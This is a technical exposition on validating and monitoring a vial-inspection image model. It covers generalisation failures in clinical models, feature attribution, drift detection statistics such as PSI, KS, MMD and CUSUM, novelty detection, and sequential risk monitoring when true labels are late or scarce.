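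The alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that needed a threshold of 14 but copied the threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60 percent. When thresholds were set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

These results may be somewhat too favourable. All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study does not show how well it works in a hospital that installs it unchanged. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, up to 30 percent of cases at one site. The definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors order tests and antibiotics, so an alert can count as correct because it prompted those orders. The researchers found no change in the sepsis rate after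 installation, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They still advise every hospital to test the model locally, which is sensible given that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

### Models that read chest X-rays

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest images. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 papers and kept the 61 that were relevant and well enough documented. They judged none of the models fit for potential clinical use, although reported accuracies for the X-ray models ranged from 88 to 99 percent.

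Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of these the test collection accidentally included the model's training images. Many papers relied on a single small test set, where cross-validation would have given a steadier estimate. Some used children as the healthy comparison group, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. The review mostly judged methods from the papers and did not rerun the models, so it shows that the evidence was inadequate, but not that every model would have failed.

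More recent work has better external data. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford in California and from two hospitals in Hanoi. The first network's average ROC area fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford on the eight findings both collections covered. In Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings, probably because the labels were better. Five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, while a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports. An external result can therefore differ from an internal one because the test labels are better, even if the model is no better or worse.

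At the threshold chosen on NIH data, the first network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42 percent at the NIH to 0.8 percent at Stanford, where it detected one in 121 of the images that showed fluid. Its ROC area for that finding at Stanford was still above 0.82, so the main fault lay in the threshold, as it did with sepsis. A drug company that moves the vial model to a second factory should check the threshold there before retraining the model.

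### What feature attribution can and cannot do

According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, draft Annex 22 also calls for manufacturers to use feature attribution during testing, and names the methods SHAP and LIME. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. LIME hides random parts of an image, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the changes. SHAP averages a part's contribution over the possible combinations of other visible parts.

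Suppose a vial image has two relevant areas, a crack and a lamp reflection. The score is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.4 with only the crack visible, 0.3 with only the reflection visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the crack adds 0.3 if the reflection is hidden and 0.6 if it is visible, so the crack's SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the reflection. The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores with both areas visible and both hidden. The reflection contributes almost as much to the score as the crack, and an engineer would want to know why.

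The method suits models with a few named inputs better than image models. The British medicines regulator MHRA gives the example of a model that uses body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure, where a weight for each input is easy to interpret. For an image, the result is a heat map. A bright patch over the neck of the vial could mean that the model has detected a crack, a reflection or a slightly different shade of glass.

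Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can reveal individual errors. They made 303,768 decisions with each network and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If correct decisions tended to come with maps concentrated there, a map concentrated elsewhere would warn of an error. Adding this measure to the model's confidence improved the detection of false positives by no more than 0.011 in ROC area, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range. For one network, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi. An error detector tuned at the NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them.

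The maps also highlighted the wrong place fairly often. On 520 findings at Stanford, one common type of map had its brightest point inside the radiologists' outline in 58 percent of cases for one network and 38 percent for the other. Radiologists asked to mark the same findings reached 89 percent. Different attribution methods often gave conflicting results for the same decision. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a biased model.

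This is strong evidence against using heat maps to approve individual decisions, but it has little bearing on their use in development. Concentration on the chest is a coarse measure because it would not reveal a shortcut inside the chest, such as a tube that doctors inserted during treatment. The study also did not test whether engineers can find a shared shortcut by examining many maps together. Zech and colleagues found one clue this way, the letters on the X-rays. The National Academies committee compares such explanations to debuggers, the tools programmers use to trace faults, and notes that they take a lot of labour.

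On the vial line, attribution is most useful for suggesting possible problems that the team can test. If the heat maps of many rejected vials are bright in the lower left corner, an engineer can cover that corner in every tuning image and measure sensitivity again. If sensitivity clearly falls, the model depends on something in that corner, and the uncovered images may show a date stamp or the edge of the guide rail there. However, the inspector at the reject bin should not release a vial just because its heat map looks odd.

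## Detecting drift in the input data

The vial model's parameters stay fixed after release, but the glass, the lamps and the camera can all change. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models age under such changes. They paired four kinds of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it at a randomly chosen later time. The models deteriorated in 91 percent of the pairs, although the researchers had picked datasets without abrupt changes.

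The 91 percent figure is weak evidence of how often an image classifier would deteriorate, because all the models predicted quantities, such as minutes of delay, and 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports or share prices. A more useful result for the vial line is that, on the same data, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model stayed accurate. A change in the data is therefore a reason to check a model, but does not show that the model has got worse.

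### Three kinds of drift

The joint distribution of inputs and answers gives the probability of every combination of an image and its correct label. With X for the input and Y for the correct answer, the joint probability splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 vials have a scratch on the neck, and 20 of those scratches count as critical defects. The joint probability of "scratched and critical" is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 20 vials a day. The first factor changes if a rough guide rail doubles the number of scratches, and the second changes if the company decides to count shallower scratches as critical too.

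Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of monitoring methods, define three kinds of drift by what changes and what stays the same:

| Kind of drift | Changes | Stays the same | On the vial line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | New glass is greener, but the same marks count as defects |
| Changed prevalence (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A bad delivery doubles the defects, which look the same as before |
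| Changed relation (concept shift) | P(Y given X) | P(X) | The same scratches appear, but more of them now count as critical |

When defects become more common, the same ambiguous image is also more likely to show one.

If only the relation between the images and the correct answers changes, the images stay the same, so no test on the images alone can detect the change. Oda (2026) confirmed this in *What Changed?* using simulated data, where a detector that compared only inputs missed every such change. Oda's method trains two classifiers to guess whether a case is old or new, one from the input alone and the other from the input and the correct answer. If the second classifier is more accurate, the relation has changed. The method raised no false alarms in 40 simulated runs and missed none of the 30 drifts, though so few runs cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 9 percent. The method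 also needs the correct answers, and when Oda delayed these by 1,000 cases, it detected changes in the relation 1,000 cases later.

### Choosing a reference sample and a window

A drift test compares a recent window of images with a reference sample, which should represent the conditions in which the team validated the model. The enriched test set is a poor reference because 9 percent of its vials are defective, more than in normal production, so the test could raise an alarm on the first normal day. The training images are also unsuitable if the team wants to compare the model's scores, since an overfitted model gives more extreme scores to images it has trained on. A better reference is an unselected sample from the weeks when the model ran alongside the existing inspection, if it covers all three glass suppliers and the usual range of lighting.

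Planned changes need separate references. If the line fills 2 ml vials on Monday and 20 ml vials on Tuesday, both days will differ from a reference that mixes the two sizes. The team should also leave out any feature that always increases with time, such as a serial number. Oda points out that these features distinguish any two windows even if nothing else has changed.

Comparing each week's data with the previous week's hides slow drift. If lamps dim by 0.5 percent a week, each week will look much like the last, but after a year the lamps will have lost 23 percent of their brightness. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which describes an adaptive model for an industrial process, replaces the reference only after adjusting the model to the new data. By the same logic, a static model should keep its reference until the company releases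 a new version.

A short window reveals a sudden change quickly but contains fewer images, which makes small changes hard to detect. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested this on chest X-rays by gradually raising the share of male patients. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 40 percent increase at the 5 percent significance level. With 500 images, its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) never fell below 0.1.

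A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, while the vial line takes that many photographs in under an hour. But only about four of those vials are defective, so if a new kind of crack appears and the good vials stay the same, 99.9 percent of the window is unchanged and the test will probably miss the change. The team can run a second comparison on the roughly 1,100 vials the model rejects each day, about 9 percent of which are defective. This would reveal changes in the defects the model catches, but not in those it misses.

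### Brightness, learned features or scores

The simplest thing to monitor is a physical measurement, such as the brightness or sharpness of each image. If brightness falls, a technician knows to check the lamps. But simple measurements can miss complicated changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), an FDA-led study, found that basic image statistics such as average brightness could not reliably tell chest X-rays from other types of medical image.

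Learned features are the numbers that a neural network calculates from an image before it produces its output. They can capture shapes and textures that nobody thought to measure, but a technician can't tell from a change in one of them what to repair. The team can also monitor the model's scores, which needs no extra network.

In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of drift tests, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered datasets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. With 1,000 new images, tests on a classifier's scores detected 70 percent of the changes, while the same kind of test on raw pixels detected 54 percent.

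Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found that whether it is better to test scores or learned features depends on the kind of drift. Scores were better for detecting changes in prevalence, which is expected because more patients with a disease means more high scores. Learned features were better for detecting changes in the images. With 250 mammography examinations, tests on scores detected 25 percent of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on the features of any trained network detected at least 80 percent.

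The team should monitor both the images and the scores, because a change in the images can make the model miss more defects without visibly changing the distribution of scores. If new glass on the vial line made the model miss 50 more defects a day, only 50 of the 100,000 scores would have to change, which is too few to show up in the overall distribution.

A measure can also be useful for monitoring even if it is bad at telling defective parts from good ones. In *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025), a method based on distances between learned features caught every defect in the test but also flagged so many good parts that its accuracy was only 72 percent. The paper notes that the method is sensitive to small variations among good parts and proposes using it to detect worn sensors or changes in lighting.

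### Population stability index and Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants have changed. The team divides a measurement into groups and compares the share of images in each:

PSI = sum over all groups of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Suppose that a new lamp makes the vial images slightly brighter:

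| Brightness | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |
| Dark | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Normal | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Bright | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Very bright | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual rule that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The new lamp would therefore not cause an alarm.

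The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no groups. For every value z, it compares the share of images at or below z in the two samples, and takes the largest difference:

D = largest value of |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

In the table, 70 percent of the reference images and 60 percent of the current ones are of normal brightness or darker, so D is at least 0.10. At the 5 percent level, D counts as a change if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With a very large reference sample, a D of 0.10 exceeds this limit once the window has about 185 vials.

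Both methods examine one measurement at a time, so they can miss a change in how measurements combine. For example, bright images might once have been sharp and now be blurred, while the overall shares of bright and blurred images stay the same.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier for old and new

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. It uses a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as their features move apart. A common estimate is:

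MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the average similarity between images is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between the two samples, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. To test whether this could be chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the images between the samples and recalculates MMD². If only 1 percent of the shuffled values are at least 0.2, the p-value is about 0.01. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size, and two samples of 1,000 images already make about two million.

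The team can also train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. They label the reference images "old" and the recent ones "new", train the classifier on half of them, and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. On 1,000 test images, half of them new, guessing gives 527 or more right answers less than 5 percent of the time, so even an accuracy of 53 percent is evidence of drift. The images that the classifier most confidently labels "new" can also hint at what has changed. However, the team must train a new classifier for each window, and the method needs a fair number of images. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the method detected only 21 percent of changes with 100 new images but 67 percent with 10,000.

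### Cumulative-sum charts

Slow drift may never make a single day look unusual. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart deals with this by adding up small deviations from day to day. Zamzmi and colleagues give the usual formulas for a daily value x with a normal average of μ:

- upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + x − μ − k)
- lower sum = min(0, previous lower sum + x − μ + k)

The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, keeps ordinary variation from building up. The chart raises an alarm when the upper sum rises above h or the lower sum falls below −h, where h is commonly four standard deviations. (The paper prints the second condition as the lower sum rising above h, which is impossible because that sum is never positive.)

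Suppose the model normally rejects 1,100 vials a day with a standard deviation of 40, so k is 20 and h is 160. A thin film on the lens then raises the average to 1,140. The upper sum grows by about 20 a day, and the chart raises an alarm after eight or nine days on average. A simpler chart that reacts only when a single day's count exceeds 1,220 vials, three standard deviations above normal, would take about 44 days. However, the CUSUM chart gives more false alarms. If the daily counts follow a bell curve and nothing changes, it gives one about every 168 days, compared with about every 370 days for the simpler chart with limits on both sides.

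### Why false alarms are common

Two samples from the same production line never have exactly the same shares in every group, so PSI is above zero even without drift. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, build on an earlier result for how PSI varies by chance. With B groups and samples of n and m cases, PSI without drift approximately follows

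chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom × (1/n + 1/m)

A chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom has a mean of B − 1. With ten groups, 100 recent images, a very large reference set and no drift, PSI therefore averages 9 × 1/100 = 0.09, just below the customary alarm level of 0.1. It exceeds that level in about 35 percent of such comparisons.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples and found an average PSI of 0.0183, against an expected 0.0180. They report using 500 cases per sample, but their formula gives 0.0180 for 1,000 per sample. They advise at least five expected cases in every group and at least 400 cases in each sample.

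With very large samples, the customary alarm level can instead miss a real change. The new lamp gave a PSI of 0.08 with five groups. If each sample has 100,000 vials, chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.00008, so the change is certainly real, but it doesn't trigger an alarm. If the window has only 100 vials, chance alone gives an average of 0.04 and quite often 0.08 or more.

But an alarm for every statistically significant difference would go off almost daily, because one day's vials always differ slightly from another's. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) instead measures how much normal windows differ from the reference, and compares each new window's difference with those. On the vial line, the team could calculate PSI for 100 normal days. If it stayed below 0.02 on 99 of them, 0.02 would be a sensible alarm level, and the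 PSI with the new lamp would exceed it.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. A team that tests 20 features every day at the 1 percent level can expect 20 × 30 × 0.01 = 6 false alarms in 30 days. If the features are independent, at least one gives a false alarm on 18 percent of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 percent for each feature and about one false alarm in 100 days. The correction makes small changes harder to detect, and it is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, such as the brightness of neighbouring parts of an image.

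Even a corrected test will eventually raise a false alarm if the team repeats it for long enough. Oda describes a method that works like a series of bets. A program starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the new cases differ from the reference. If they don't, it has no advantage, and the chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5 percent over the whole period until the first alarm. In Oda's experiments, the method took about 20 percent longer to detect drift than repeated testing.

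### Detectors compared over 30 days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared false alarms from five detectors on about 30,000 records from a US income survey, with 14 features such as age and occupation. Each day for 30 days, a program drew a random batch from the same data, so every alarm was false. Singh used batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each run five times. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years over ten days.

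The detectors were PSI with ten groups and an alarm level of 0.2, the KS test, MMD, a classifier that distinguishes old data from new, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two distributions directly. The last two columns show the share of drift days on which each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Detection of a 5-year change | Detection of a 20-year change |
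|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

PSI's false alarms fell roughly as sharply as the chi-square formula predicts, but at a batch size of 100 they occurred on 29 days, which is too many. The formula would give only about seven days if all 14 features had ten equal groups and an alarm on any one feature counted. Some features probably had categories with very few people, for which the formula does not hold. Singh does not state how many features had to change before a day counted as an alarm.

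Singh's false alarm counts for the KS test look too low. Even a single test at the 5 percent level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh reports at most 0.4. Singh also claims that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical numbers with and without it, possibly because the software had already applied a correction in both cases. The corrected level for 14 features is given as 0.007, when 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036. The study is good evidence against using PSI on small batches, but not a reliable basis for ranking the other detectors.

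The MMD result also needs care. MMD combines all features into one distance, so in unscaled data a feature with large values, such as capital gains in dollars, can hide a change in age. Singh does not list rescaling among the preparation steps. Rabanser and colleagues applied MMD to compressed images and found it about as good as a series of KS tests.

*AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, tested drift detection on real differences between hospitals. It ran KS tests with a Bonferroni correction on 34 features of patient records, using an alarm level set in advance on data from one hospital. The tests detected every batch of 500 or more patients from a second hospital and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. Two hospitals can differ much more than one hospital does from month to month, so slow drift would be harder to detect.

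Some systems have to decide within seconds whether their input has drifted, before they have hundreds of images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) examined this problem with drones in mind in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three networks to recognise types of landscape in one collection of aerial photographs, then tested them on images of the same types from two other collections. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent on one of these collections.

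They then tested detectors on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Most improved with larger windows, but the Cramér-von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, detected the change reliably with only 16 images. The measure counts only windows of changed images, so it does not measure false alarms, and a detector that raised an alarm for every window would get a perfect score. The changed images also came from entirely different collections, whereas a drone would often meet a change gradually.

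### Harmless drift

Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images supposedly come from the same distribution. The tests detected a difference between the two sets. Many of the images most typical of the difference showed the digit 6, which leaned slightly to the right in the training data. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value below one in a billion, yet the difference did not harm the classifier.

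They suggest labelling a small number of images that the old-or-new classifier scores as most typical of the new data, and checking the model's performance on them. On the vial line, an inspector could examine the 50 vials that look most unlike the reference. A high error rate among these would be a warning, but not an estimate of the error rate for the whole line.

### Single images outside the operating conditions

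A population can drift while every image in it remains acceptable. If the lamps lose 5 percent of their brightness, each vial is still within the permitted range of 70 to 110 percent, but the average has clearly moved. Conversely, one vial lying on its side does not visibly change the day's averages, although the model may never have trained on such an image. Tests that compare whole samples do not help detect it, and Rabanser and colleagues say that theirs cannot be used to determine whether a single image is unusual.

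Such inputs can cause sudden errors, which Guan and colleagues call "hard failures", in contrast to the gradual decline caused by drift. To catch these inputs, a program has to check every image before anyone relies on the model's answer. The simplest checks are fixed rules taken from the description of operating conditions. They can reject an image that is too dark or blurred, or one in which the container size doesn't match the machine setting.

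For conditions that nobody has written a rule for, the program needs a novelty detector. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes this as a function that gives each image a score for how unusual it is, combined with a threshold. Zamzmi and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, among other scores:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of an image's features, μ is the list of their normal averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose brightness and sharpness normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. An image two standard deviations above average in brightness but two below in sharpness has a distance of about 6.3. The second distance is larger because that image breaks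 the usual pattern, which checking each feature separately would miss.

Zamzmi and colleagues flagged an image when its score was more than three standard deviations from the average for normal images. This caught 98 percent of the images from other types of radiology among chest X-rays and, in a separate test, about the same share of CT scans taken at the wrong angle. It caught only 85 percent of children's X-rays among adults' X-rays, which they resemble more closely.

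Single-image detectors did much worse on the aerial photographs, where the differences were subtle. Almansour and Tonguz tested six, and their areas under the ROC curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95 percent of the changed images, the detectors also flagged 83 to 88 percent of the ordinary ones. On the vial line, that false-alarm rate would send more than 80,000 good vials a day to an inspector.

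The model's confidence cannot safely replace a novelty detector. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that some networks give very confident answers for inputs far from their training data. A misted vial could therefore score near zero and go on to packing, instead of falling in the "undecided" range that sends a vial to an inspector.

The team can choose the threshold based on how many vials an inspector has time to examine. If that is 100 a day, the team can flag the most unusual 0.1 percent of normal images, then measure how many misted, tilted and wrongly sized vials the detector catches at that setting. The detector will probably miss a vial with a new kind of hairline crack, because almost everything in its image looks normal.

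## Detecting loss of performance when true labels are late or missing

Even with a perfect novelty detector, the factory would not know how many defective vials the model misses. The inspector at the reject bin provides true labels only for rejected vials. If sensitivity falls from 98 to 94 percent, the inspector finds 94 defective vials among 1,093 rejects instead of 98 among 1,097. That change is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily variation, although the number of defective vials reaching packing has tripled from two to six.

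In other fields the labels arrive late. A bank, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Many engineers therefore monitor changes in the inputs instead, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found such changes correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

### One change in the data, two possible causes

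Their running example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening time drops, subscribers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a program may have failed to match subscribers to their listening records and filled in zeros. In that case, the subscribers' behavior hasn't changed and only the model's inputs are wrong.

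Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 without current labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old, labelled subscribers who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport matches current subscribers with old ones and transfers the old labels to them, assuming that the records changed but the outcomes did not. The table gives the average error of each F1 estimate, where F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

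| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption about the cause was right. Otherwise it did worse than assuming F1 had stayed the same. The cause is similarly unclear when images from the vial line get darker, because the glass may be darker or somebody may have shortened the camera's exposure. The images may look alike in both cases, but a log of the exposure setting would distinguish them.

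Leest and colleagues propose a method that relies on logs of this kind. It reproduces each recorded fault on old labelled data, reweights the data to match the current population, and runs the model on the result. Repeating this with one fault repaired shows roughly how much the repair would improve performance. They tested the method on twelve weeks of subscriber data, to which they had added five faults. The size of a change in the data was a poor guide to how much it harmed performance. In week 6, a failure to retrieve user profiles affected a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 12, updating the badly outdated listening data would even have lowered F1.

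The method also failed badly once. In week 8, the model's performance dropped sharply as the share of subscribers who left almost doubled, but the estimate did not reflect the drop. Because labels arrived 37 days late, the company would not have noticed for more than a month.

### Two cases with identical images

Some losses of performance would not show up in any log of the camera or the lamps. Suppose the model accepts 1,000 vials a day with a shallow scratch on the neck. Normally one of these scratches goes through the glass, which accounts for one of the two daily misses. Then the supplier changes how it cools the glass, and five of the 1,000 scratches go through. The extra depth does not show in the photographs. The line now produces 104 defective vials a day, the model catches the same 98, and sensitivity falls to 94 percent.

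A drift test on the photographs would detect no drift. A program that estimates the misses from the photographs must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Any estimate made without current labels has to assume that something has stayed the same, and the photographs alone cannot confirm that assumption.

### Estimates from confidence and from the confusion matrix

The simplest estimate uses the model's confidence scores. If the scores are correct defect probabilities, the expected number of misses is their sum over all accepted vials. Dividing the sum for the rejected vials by the sum for all vials gives the estimated sensitivity. On an average day, the 98,903 accepted vials would have a mean defect probability of about 0.002 percent, which adds up to two misses.

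This estimate is reliable only if the scores stay calibrated. If the true average were 0.006 percent, six defective vials would get through while the estimate remained at two. Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes about as many labelled vials as counting the misses directly. A model can also still rank cases well when its probabilities are wrong. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models' ranking of patients remained stable, but their calibration got worse because the frequency of the injury and its relation to the inputs changed.

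Importance weighting can use the same few groups that the team defined for testing. Suppose that 10 percent of the labelled defective vials were photographed in dim light, and that the model missed 11 percent of these and 1 percent of the others, so 2 percent overall. If dim light now affects 40 percent of all vials, and defects are equally common in any light, the estimated miss rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%

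This is correct if vials that look alike are as likely to be defective now as before. The old labelled data must also include vials like the current ones, because weighting cannot make up for kinds of vial that are missing from it.

A third estimate uses the confusion matrix, the table of correct and wrong decisions from the final test. It works when only the prevalence has changed. The share of vials that the model rejects is then a mixture of the known sensitivity and the known false alarm rate, and the team can solve for the prevalence:

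prevalence = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) mention this approach, under the name black-box shift estimation, in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. When a bad delivery of glass doubles the daily defects to 200, the model rejects an average of 1,194 vials a day. The formula gives (0.01194 − 0.01) / 0.97, or 0.2 percent, which matches the true defect rate. At 98 percent sensitivity, the model misses an average of four defective vials a day.

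The formula cannot detect a fall in sensitivity, because it assumes that sensitivity has not changed. If sensitivity falls to 94 percent, the model rejects 1,093 vials, and the formula gives 96 defective vials and 1.9 misses. The estimated number of misses falls slightly, while the real number triples. The formula is also sensitive to small changes in the false alarm rate. If the model wrongly rejects 1.1 percent of good vials instead of 1 percent, the formula gives about twice the real number of defective vials.

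| Estimate based on | What has to stay the same | A change on the vial line that misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | Calibration of the scores | More of the shallow scratches go through the glass |
| Importance weighting | The share of defects among vials that look alike | A shorter exposure makes clear glass look like dark glass |
| The confusion matrix | Sensitivity and false alarm rate | A dimmer lamp hides faint cracks |

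These estimates take almost no effort to calculate, so the team may as well include them. A bad result is a reason to investigate, but a good one is only weak evidence that performance has held up, because the estimates can look normal even when the changes in the last column have occurred.

### Sequential risk monitoring

With some current labels, the team can monitor performance itself and ignore harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm for this. Their "risk" is an average loss, such as the share of wrong answers. The monitor works as follows:

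1. Before release, the team measures the risk on a labelled reference sample and calculates an upper bound U, which the true risk probably does not exceed.
2. It chooses a tolerance, the increase in risk that it is willing to accept.
3. In use, it adds each newly labelled case and recalculates a lower bound L on the current risk.
4. It raises an alarm as soon as L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

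If U is 2.4 percent and the tolerance is one percentage point, for example, the alarm comes when L passes 3.4 percent.

L cannot be an ordinary confidence bound, because repeated checks would eventually cause a false alarm, as they do in drift tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. If U has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, and L has at most a 2.5 percent chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds for any kind of drift, even if the labels arrive late. It requires independent cases, a loss with a fixed maximum, and labelled cases that are representative of the cases the model is used on.

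They tested the monitor on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. They blurred the digits, drew zigzag lines over them or shifted them sideways, and ran each version 50 times. Only the shift consistently harmed the network, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a test on colour photographs with three densities of fog, only the densest consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm. A sensitive test on the inputs would probably have flagged all of these changes.

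The monitor can be slow to raise an alarm after a long period of good performance. When the data may keep drifting, it tracks the average risk since the start, so good months offset bad ones. Suppose the miss rate was 2 percent for 300 days and then jumps to 6 percent. The average reaches 3 percent only after another 100 days, even if the team knows every label. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur. If each test has a false alarm risk of 0.1 percent and a new one starts every day, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days.

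Small losses of performance take the longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same problem, and that method's expected detection delay grows as the rise in risk gets smaller.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

True labels are expensive, while unlabelled images cost nothing. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both. A second model labels the unlabelled cases, and a few true labels show how far its labels can be trusted. In the simplest version, the estimate is

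risk = risk on unlabelled cases, by the second model's labels + (true risk on labelled cases − risk on labelled cases, by the second model's labels)

Suppose the deployed model has an error rate of 3.0 percent on 10,000 unlabelled images, measured against the second model's labels. On the labelled images, its error rate is 4.0 percent against the true labels and 2.5 percent against the second model's. The estimated error rate is then 3.0 + (4.0 − 2.5) = 4.5 percent. The term in brackets corrects for the second model's average error, so the estimate is right on average however bad that model is. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the program raises the alarm sooner. The program can also adjust the second model's weight, as long as it bases each adjustment on earlier data.

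The alarm rule and the form of the false-alarm guarantee are the same as before. Methods that use no labels also have guarantees, but Zhang and colleagues note that these depend on calibration assumptions that are difficult to validate.

In their image experiment, noise in the photographs gradually increased, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm in the period studied. In a second experiment, a language model answered increasingly difficult questions. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

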